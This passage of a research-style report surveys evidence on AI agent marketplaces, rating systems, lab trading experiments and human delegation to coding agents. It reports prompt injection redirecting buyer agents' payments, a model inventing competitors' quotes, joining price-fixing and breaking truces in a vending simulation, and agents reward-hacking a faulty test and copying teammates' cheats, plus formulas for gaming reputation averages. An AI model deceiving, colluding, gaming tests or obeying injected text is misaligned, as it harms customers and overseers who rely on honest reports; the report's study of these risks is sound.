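An empty registration can be legitimate. For example, the platform Nookplot seems to have registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. But empty registrations rarely become working agents. Among agents on Ethereum whose owners added a file after registering, 92% got it within a day. An identity that has been empty for a month will probably stay empty, so a large number of empty identities is not a sign that more working agents are coming.

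The two studies also evidently count differently, so comparing them would produce false trends. The May study read the blockchain records directly, while Jin's team took totals from a public registry service. A comparison would suggest that between May and August Base lost 10,000 identities and BNB Smart Chain's ratings fell from 29,444 to 11,705, even though the reputation contract never deletes a rating, including one the reviewer has withdrawn.

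### Who leaves ratings, and what they cost

Anyone can rate an agent on ERC-8004 except the agent's registered owner and authorised operators, and an owner can avoid this restriction by opening a new wallet. Reviewers don't need to have bought anything. In the May data, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of signed transfer that x402 uses, though some of the others could have paid another way.

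A few accounts leave most of the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers left all 29,444 ratings. Among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, Liu found that one address gave 645 of the 980 ratings.

The scores do not share a scale, because reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts. On Base, 732 ratings reported an agent's "revenues", with a median of $1,661.50. The x402 payments that the researchers could trace to individual agents there had a median total of 70 cents per agent. The two figures may cover different agents, but the registry does not require revenue claims to match payments.

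The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, which makes scores easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a single new rating can move the mean to any target t:

rating needed = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero, and the contract accepts numbers that size. A cap of 100 would prevent this but leave a slower method:

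number of perfect ratings needed = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more ratings, all perfect, to raise its average to 90. The median agent needed only one. A rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, so four would cost about one cent. Even on Ethereum, the most expensive of the three chains, a rating cost 5.5 cents.

There are also signs that people manufacture ratings in bulk. The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it and flagged reviewers with a common funder:

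| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

As with payment fleets, a shared funder does not prove a shared owner. But the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

Automated ratings are not necessarily dishonest promotion. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the groups could be services that check thousands of agents and publish the results. Their ratings would be useful, but each service would still be one reviewer giving its opinion, not thousands of customers reporting their experience.

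*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting a group's influence to the amount of trust that honest agents outside the group extend to it. Fake accounts would then gain nothing by praising each other. The rule is difficult to apply in a new market because somebody has to be trusted first.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines a further weakness of honestly earned reputations. As an agent's reputation improves, clients trust it with larger jobs, so the reputation becomes more valuable to keep and more tempting to exploit. Suppose an owner expects a good rating to bring in an extra $20 a month for a year. The rating is worth $240, so an owner who cares only about money would keep a $1,000 advance and deliver nothing. The owner could then start again under another name, since ERC-8004 does not tie an identity to a verified person or firm. Years of good ratings on one-cent purchases are therefore weak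 evidence that an agent will fulfill a $1,000 contract.

### Markets where agents sell to agents

Agentverse, a platform from Fetch.ai, lets developers host agents, list them and charge for their work. Its registry held more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, as Dey and Viradecha (2026) report in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*. Their audit found star ratings and interaction counts, but no revenue statistics and no mechanism for discovering prices. An interaction could be a sale, a free query or a developer's test, so these counts cannot show whether agents earn anything.

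Less outside evidence is available on two other agent networks, Virtuals Protocol and Olas. Dey and Viradecha did not audit Virtuals because it had no comparably documented interface to test. Olas held 605 ERC-8004 identities on Base in May, each linked to a separate service, but this count measures supply. Any sales total from either network would need the same checks as x402's, starting with whether buyer and seller are independent.

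ERC-8183, a newer standard, could produce better data. A client deposits the payment for a job, a provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. Public records of these deposits would show completed jobs, refunds and returning clients. However, one operator could act as client, provider and evaluator for little more than the network fees, so an observer would need to check who controls all three.

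### Markets where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software post paid tasks for people, such as photographing a shop or collecting a package. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but its homepage doesn't list how many tasks have been completed or paid for. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, includes the founder's claim of 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. All of these figures come from the company itself. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, which a marketplace can sell even if no tasks are completed.

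There are far fewer listings than profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) retrieved 303 listings on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, while the homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties". The larger number matches the total places for workers across the 303 listings, since one request for social-media likes can offer 500 places. Their breakdown suggests that about 295 places, or 2.4%, had been filled. People had submitted 50,953 applications, about 173 for each filled place.

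For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings from RentAHuman and a rival on 31 May. The sample was not random, and some site searches failed. Of the 981 listings, 531 had already been cancelled and 37 were marked "completed". But 35 of those 37 had no places filled, so a "completed" status did not mean that somebody had done the job. This indicates that a requester can close a listing without filling it.

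It is also unclear how many of the clients are agents. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, though a person can also use those channels. In May, 72 of 779 genuine task listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and one display name accounted for half of the 72. These figures do not show a decline, because the labels are unreliable. In February the site labelled 300 of its 303 listings "human", including all 99 that came through software channels.

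Neither study could observe payments, repeat clients or disputes, so the only outside evidence on payment comes from people who tried the site. A co-author of the February study followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and submitted proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A WIRED reporter earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Two testers are too few to show how often workers on a large site get paid. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, so it could answer that question by publishing how much it has released to workers and refunded to clients, along with the share of clients who have hired again.

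RentAHuman's rivals appear nearly empty. YeckehZaare's searches found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. A check in August found none on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans. TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com* (2026) lists all-time revenue of $92 for a similar site as of 23 November. That figure comes from the site's payment processor, so it is better evidence than RentAHuman's profile count.

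### Four candidate indicators

Four measures could do better than counts of listings, identities or stars. Their false-alarm rates are still unknown, so the table compares them on the other four tests:

| Indicator | Likely lead time | Cheapest way to fake it | Denominator | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who cover their running costs | Short | Pay oneself | Distinct sellers | Blockchain for receipts, none for costs |
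| Buyers who come back | Medium | Script the return visits | Everyone who first bought in a given month | Blockchain, or the marketplace's own reports |
| Ratings that predict later quality | Long | Recognise the testers and serve them well | Test purchases | None until somebody runs the test |
| Prices that respond to competition | Medium | List a cheaper copy of one's own service | Services that face a new rival | Archived price lists |

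The choice of denominator matters most for the first measure. If a simple service costs $5 a month to run, it costs about $46 over the 280 days that Ling and colleagues studied. The closest threshold they report is $50, which 134 addresses in the x402 catalogue had reached. That is 17% of the distinct addresses but only 0.5% of the listings. The 17% may be too high, because it includes payments from sellers' own wallets, or too low, because some sellers had only just joined. Thousands of hobbyists could also cover costs of $5 a month without the market affecting anyone else, so this measure would probably produce many false alarms on its own.

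Measuring repeat purchases requires following groups of buyers over time, because an influx of new buyers can make a growing market look as if it is losing customers. Suppose 100 people buy in January and 30 of them return in February, when 900 new buyers also arrive. Although 30% of January's buyers came back, they make up only about 3% of February's buyers.

A returning buyer may also be an agent carrying out an old instruction, much as the heartbeat brings agents back to Moltbook. Repeat hiring on a job board is better evidence than repeated calls to a data service, because somebody usually has to describe a new task and choose a new worker. Repeat hiring is probably the best of the four measures for job markets, but tracking it depends on companies such as RentAHuman releasing the data.

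Testing whether ratings predict quality would be cheap. A researcher could record every seller's rating on one day, buy the same service from highly and poorly rated sellers over the next month, and have someone who does not know the ratings grade the results. At AgentMarketIndex's average list price of 3.3 cents a call, 1,000 purchases would cost about $33. Buying from new wallets would make it harder for sellers to recognise the testers and give them better service than other customers. If ratings did predict quality, that would only be an early sign, or "canary" in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense, because more trade might never follow.

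Price competition is harder to detect. x402 lets sellers charge a variable amount, and 259 listings offered this option, but 185 of them came from a single address that had never received a payment. Sellers with fixed prices may still be competing, since they can lower those prices. One test would be to wait until a new seller offers an existing service, then track the older seller's price against the prices of similar services that have no new rival. Without that comparison, a general fall in the cost of running AI models would look like competition. The test would also need to count only services with independent buyers, because two scripts can repeatedly undercut each other without making a sale.

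### The comparison with early markets for people

Successful marketplaces for people also began with very little trade, so low trade in an agent marketplace's first year is not evidence of failure. eBay, for example, started in 1995 as a hobby project on its founder's personal website.

eBay's early record did, however, contain something that most agent markets have yet to show. When its internet provider began charging $250 a month in early 1996, the founder, Pierre Omidyar, asked sellers for a share of each sale, and the fees covered the bill in the first month. The sellers were giving up money they had received from strangers. Coinbase's fee for x402 payments, by contrast, coincided with a sharp fall in the daily count.

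eBay's ratings also came to affect prices. The site at first let any user rate any other, as ERC-8004 does now, and later accepted only ratings tied to a transaction. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues sold matched sets of old postcards through an established eBay account and through new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more to the established seller. Nobody has shown a comparable premium for a well-rated agent.

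By contrast, Homejoy, a home-cleaning marketplace, attracted customers with heavily discounted first cleanings, but many did not return at full price, and it closed in 2015. These are only two cases, chosen with hindsight, and a fair comparison would follow every marketplace founded in the same years. Still, they suggest checking whether customers return and pay the full cost, which can be done even when sales are small.

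A large number of sellers also means less in agent markets than in these predecessors, because software can copy a seller thousands of times in an afternoon. Airbnb hosts need a room to list, so early growth in listings gave travellers more rooms to book. Even on RentAHuman, where the workers are real people, paid tasks were scarce, and recruiting more workers would not fix that.

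## Experiments with agents that trade and work together

Payment ledgers and job boards record what agents did, but not what would have happened otherwise. In an experiment, researchers can run the same task with and without one feature and measure the difference. However, experiments are less realistic. In most studies so far, one team chose the models, wrote the rules and controlled every agent, whereas an open ecosystem has many owners with conflicting aims.

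### How buyer agents choose a seller

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which every customer and every business has its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent might need a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating. It searches a catalogue, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one of them. The customer's gain is:

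gain = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price. If an order costs $10 on average, its value is $20, so a customer who pays $12 gains $8 if the restaurant meets every requirement and loses $12 if it lacks the outdoor seating they required.

When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

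The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the rates were 60% and 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. These rates don't measure how much customers lost by not waiting.

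Those models date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is incomplete. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel on the page at least 88% of the time. More capable models chose consistently on price and quality, though their preferences differed. On the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393. However, *PriceBench* varied the order of a list, and the leading models in the Microsoft study already handled lists well. They did poorly at waiting for offers that had not arrived yet.

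*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) comes closer to that problem. Before training in negotiation, a seller agent with three possible buyers pursued the one with a slightly higher opening bid and captured 1.5% of the available surplus. After training, the agent first held out for its list price with all three buyers and captured 84.7%. These figures come from two example transcripts, but they suggest that developers can train agents out of this habit. In an open market, each owner would still have to choose a model with that training.

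Bansal's team also tested how buyers' agents respond to dishonest sellers. Some sellers put fake awards, invented reviews or scares about rivals' food in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the seller using it.

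A buyer agent that can resist obvious tricks, such as fake system messages, may still be poor at judging advertisements. In *Toolflation* (2026), buyer agents chose among tools using only descriptions of up to 300 characters, with no prices, brand names or usage counts. Seller agents spontaneously tailored their descriptions to attract AI buyers, and this distorted the market.

### Shops run by agents

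Anthropic has tested agents with real goods and money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent, called Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment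 about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

Better models may not be the only reason the shop became profitable, because Anthropic also changed the tools and prompts over the same period, and customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. People also stocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agent out of trouble. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

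Andon Labs has since opened businesses that serve the public, and these have done worse. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026, where an agent running on Google's Gemini manages human baristas. Within weeks the café had made $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of more than $21,000, though some of the money had presumably gone on start-up expenses. The café was still unprofitable by November, according to Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café's revenue or more.

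A San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna was also losing money in September, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. A month earlier, Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and had to be reminded of it first. Many new shops and cafés with human managers lose money too, so a fair test would compare these two with similar businesses nearby.

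Simulations can be repeated more often. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 ranked first in July 2026, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechFeed. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could reach, an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

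In a competitive version of the test, where rival agents can email and pay each other, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to bargain with suppliers and took part in price-fixing schemes, although it had recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces with its rivals. A high simulated profit may therefore include money that a real business would have to return and be fined for.

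### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the clearest demonstration that agents can trade real goods with each other. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had a budget of $100. With no human intervention, the agents then advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals on Slack, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees met to exchange the goods.

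Anthropic ran four copies of this market and honoured the deals from only one. In two of the copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. When Opus sold an item in one of these copies and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

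The employees did not notice the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If neither model were favored, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Owners' satisfaction may therefore be a poor measure of how well their agents trade.

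The goods changed hands, so this small market had an effect outside itself. But Anthropic compared strong agents with weak ones, not agents with employees using an ordinary noticeboard. Some of the goods might have sold without the agents. The traders were also colleagues spending their employer's money, all the agents came from one model family, and Anthropic had not designed the market to be adversarial.

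### Diagon, where agents must hire each other

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) compared how agents did in a market for work with how the same agents did on their own, a comparison that Project Deal lacks. The market had 25 agents, five from each of five inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Within each group of five, every agent had a different skill, such as coding or data science. The 234 tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers could score the work objectively.

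Each round had eight steps:

1. Every agent receives tasks from its principal, the simulated client it works for.
2. It posts them on the market, because it may not do them itself.
3. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a plan.
4. The agent that posted the task picks a bid based on price, plan and the bidder's record, or rejects them all.
5. The winner chooses a model to carry out the work and delivers the result.
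6. The poster inspects the work without seeing its score, then pays anything from half the agreed price to all of it.
7. The poster collects the reward for the task.
8. The market adds the payment to both agents' records, and the agents update their beliefs for the next round.

Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. A run lasted 24 rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

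The reward for a contract depended on what the task would normally cost:

reward = 10 × 5 × reference cost / success rate

The 10 is the number of similar pieces of work in a contract, and the 5 is a markup. The reference cost is the cost of running a standard model on one piece, and dividing it by the success rate makes hard tasks pay more. If a piece costs 2 cents and succeeds half the time, the reward is $2. Suppose the winning bid is $1 and the contractor spends 30 cents. If the poster pays in full, the contractor earns 70 cents and the poster keeps $1, before subtracting the cost of the poster's own deliberation. If the poster pays only half, the contractor earns 20 cents and the poster keeps $1.50.

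Posters sometimes underpaid, including for 14% of adequate work. They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but their payments for partly correct work were only weakly related to its quality. Instructions to be honest did not consistently help.

Even so, agents that paid more of what they had agreed tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.44 between payment record and final wealth. Liu and colleagues conclude that bad payers were gradually pushed aside in the market. However, the correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation in wealth unexplained. It could also arise because rich agents can afford to pay in full, or because agents running on better models both earn more and pay more fairly. A run with the payment records hidden would help separate these explanations. Contractors could also earn more by using a cheaper model or a well-matched skill when it could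 do the job, because they kept the savings.

The market produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task as agents working alone, and 1.55 times as much per dollar spent on computing. Surplus is the value of the work, adjusted for quality, minus all computing costs. This result is the best laboratory evidence that agents can benefit from hiring each other.

But this result depends on generous assumptions. The researchers chose the fivefold markup, which easily covers the cost of bidding and inspection. Contracts for a single piece of work were not viable, because the agents' deliberation cost more than the trade could earn. Agents in the market could not do their own tasks, so the study does not show that they would choose to hire others if they could do the work themselves.

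Changes to the rules also had unexpected effects. When agents could see which model they were dealing with, trade between model families fell sharply, and the work did not improve. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered quality and wealth. An open market would also differ from Diagon, where reputations came from actual payments and nobody could open a second account, unlike on ERC-8004.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

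Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can read each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. They involved 20,111 agents from six leading models, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About 80% ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

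Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When the gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

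The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of the teammate. Team instructions included a sentence explaining that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment kept the instructions the same and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
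| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid cites work by Hu and co-authors in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated, perhaps because the file still contained code that passed. Warnings from an honest agent worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted in the file.

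Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of several 256-agent networks, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

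These experiments are direct evidence that agents change one another's work. When many agents on Moltbook behave alike, the cause could be a shared model, similar prompts or their owners. In Vaid's planted-record experiments, every agent had the same model, task and rules, and only the contents of the file differed. The difference in cheating must therefore be due to either the file or chance, and the large samples make chance unlikely.

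These results are not evidence of economic leverage, because no code left the test environment, no customer relied on it and no money moved. The problems were also unusual because cheating was the only way to pass, so the file both seemed to permit cheating and showed how to do it. The nearest equivalent in an open ecosystem might be the skill directory ClawHub, where a bad shortcut could spread into real software, but nobody has run the experiment there yet.

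### Preconditions worth tracking

Three of these laboratory results are worth tracking as preconditions, because agents would struggle to sustain large-scale trade with each other without them. Each resembles one of Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries, so none would be sufficient on its own.

Profit without human rescue is the easiest indicator to understand and probably the easiest to fake, because a company can quietly help its own agent. In a credible test, the company would publish every human intervention and count wages and model fees as costs, and the agent would sell to strangers for at least several months. Neither of Andon Labs' public businesses had passed such a test by autumn 2026. Success would still be weak evidence about networks of agents, since one agent can run a good café without dealing with another.

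Resistance to manipulation should be measured on the models people use, including cheap ones, because a fraudster in an open market can look for the buyer that is easiest to deceive. *BazaarBench* (2026) has a suitable design. It has 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, then switches only 20 of them to a different model, and tracks six kinds of safety failure. Testers need to update the attacks regularly, or developers will train their models to pass the published ones. Poor resistance is also a warning sign, because it could limit honest trade and help attackers.

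How much agents gain by trading instead of working alone is the most informative of the three, because without that gain owners have little reason to let their agents hire strangers. A stronger version of Diagon would let each agent choose between hiring and doing the work itself, and would count unfinished tasks as well as finished ones. It would also need repeating with every generation of models, because the gain could shrink as they improve. An agent that can do a day's programming alone, for example, may have less need to hire a contractor.

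Agent trade has moved slowly from the laboratory to open use so far. Claudius's first losses became public in June 2025, and the Stockholm café was still unprofitable 17 months later. Nine months passed between the Microsoft paper on first offers and the bargaining study that trained the habit away, and both were laboratory work. These few cases suggest a delay of one to three years between a convincing experiment and routine trade among strangers, though this is a rough guess and faster progress in AI could shorten it.

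Harmful influence among agents could arrive much sooner than profitable trade. Agents can't trade until their owners trust them with money, but a bad shortcut or a manipulative message can spread among agents that already read what others write. Moltbook's agents seem to have changed their behaviour within days of an edit to their instructions, so monitoring for this kind of influence should start before there is evidence of profitable trade.

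## Surveys and usage data on human reliance

Companies that run agents can measure how much owners trust their agents by recording what the agents may do without asking. Developers of coding agents have published fairly good data of this kind. It shows a great deal of delegation, though little of that delegation clearly depends on open networks. Much less is public about Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, two consumer agents that can spend money.

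### Four stages of reliance

Suppose a bakery owner has an agent that can order supplies. At first the owner tries it out by asking it to compare prices for cake boxes. Later the agent fills a basket and the owner approves the order. Later still it reorders on its own whenever the bill is under $200. Then the service fails for a week and the bakery runs out of boxes, because nobody remembers which supplier the agent used.

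The four stages of reliance are trying an agent, delegating with approval, delegating without approval, and being harmed when it stops. People can skip stages. For example, a programmer who approves every command may still miss a deadline when the agent is down.

The fourth stage comes closest to showing consequence, because an outage briefly reveals what happens without the agent. But the bakery depends on a single agent rather than a network of them. If that agent orders from an ordinary website, the loss isn't evidence about open ecosystems.

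### Usage data from coding agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers accounts on Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions that customers' agents take through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds approval rates.

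| Stage | Measure | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying | Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | Individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex |
| Trying | Used Codex in the past 28 days | 17.3% | Organisational users active on either |
| With approval | A person appeared to be involved | 73% | Sampled tool calls |
| With approval | User said yes | 97% | Claude Code permission prompts |
| Without approval | Full auto-approve, newer users | about 20% | Claude Code sessions |
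| Without approval | Full auto-approve, after 750 sessions | over 40% | Claude Code sessions |
| Without approval | Started with permission checks off | 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions |

None of these figures covers the fourth stage. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. An outage would presumably disrupt their work, but some of it could wait until the service came back.

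The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Codex users were still a small minority of OpenAI's customers, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output that individuals generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated roughly 20 times as much through Codex as the average person did through ChatGPT. Each week, more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once. This may be a better sign of delegation than the number of users, because it is hard to supervise three agents closely.

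Anthropic interprets the increase in auto-approval from about 20% to over 40% of sessions as growing trust, though some of it may be a selection effect. The study included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would mostly have left before reaching that point. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had apparently stopped approving each step but were still watching.

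Run length is less informative about reliance, partly because a faster model would shorten turns even if people trusted it just as much. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

The actions that matter most for harm are irreversible ones that nobody checks. Claude classified 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 27% as having no apparent human involvement. If the two were unrelated, both would apply to about 0.2% of calls, or 2,200 in the sample. The true overlap could be smaller, because people may supervise irreversible actions more closely. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer reviewed the work later. The measured overlap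 would still be worth publishing every quarter.

### What an approval is worth

Most commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agreed that constant prompts wear people down but pointed out that the check still missed 11%.

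The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace the prompts with auto mode. Even so, the experiment suggests that delegating with approval can be very close to delegating without it. People are more careful with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The refusal rate is therefore a better measure of control than the number of approvals.

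People say they want more control than this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 situations and found that they would let AI do much of a task if a person kept oversight or the final decision. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched an agent, which fits the experiment's decline in refusals over a session. Surveys of what people want are therefore a weak guide to what they will do after fifty prompts, though the first survey covered the general public and the experiment covered programming.

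Changes in default settings complicate the usage data further. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid personal and team plans. The share of actions that no person approves has presumably jumped since then, whether or not users' trust has changed. Moltbook's heartbeat causes the same problem. Measuring the trend fairly would require tracking users who chose their own setting, or large companies whose administrators still had to switch the feature on.

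### Tools that act

In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. The tools came from 19,388 MCP servers, packages that connect an agent to outside software such as a calendar or a web browser. Stein separated tools that only read or analyse from "action" tools, which make changes such as sending an email or editing a file. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The institute's summary of the same work, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%.

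The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download shows somebody installed a package, not that an agent used it. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool in the package. If a browser package has 20 tools for clicking and typing and two for reading, one installation adds 20 to the action count, even if the agent only reads pages.

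The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Like the number of listings in an agent marketplace, this measures supply, and servers have become easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers by February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

Published tools may still give early warning of what agents will soon be able to do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool (April 2025) and eight months before OpenAI did (August 2025). Stein chose this example with hindsight, and a proper test would count how many popular servers never led to a mainstream product.

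MCP servers are also the clearest link between everyday reliance on agents and an open ecosystem, since anyone can publish one and many agents can install it. Registered companies' servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, and everyone else's made up the other 42% or so. Some programmers therefore rely on strangers' software whenever their agent runs. However, most of these downloads involve one person's agent using a tool, with no other agent involved.

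### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people had set up an agent, that a quarter of them used it daily, and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

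Zuckerberg did not give the number of purchases, so the total can't be estimated precisely. It would be $20 million if one account in 100 had made a single $200 purchase, and $1 billion if half had. But just 100 such purchases would match the lowest monthly estimates of independent stablecoin payments by agents, so Muse almost certainly moves far more real money than those payments do.

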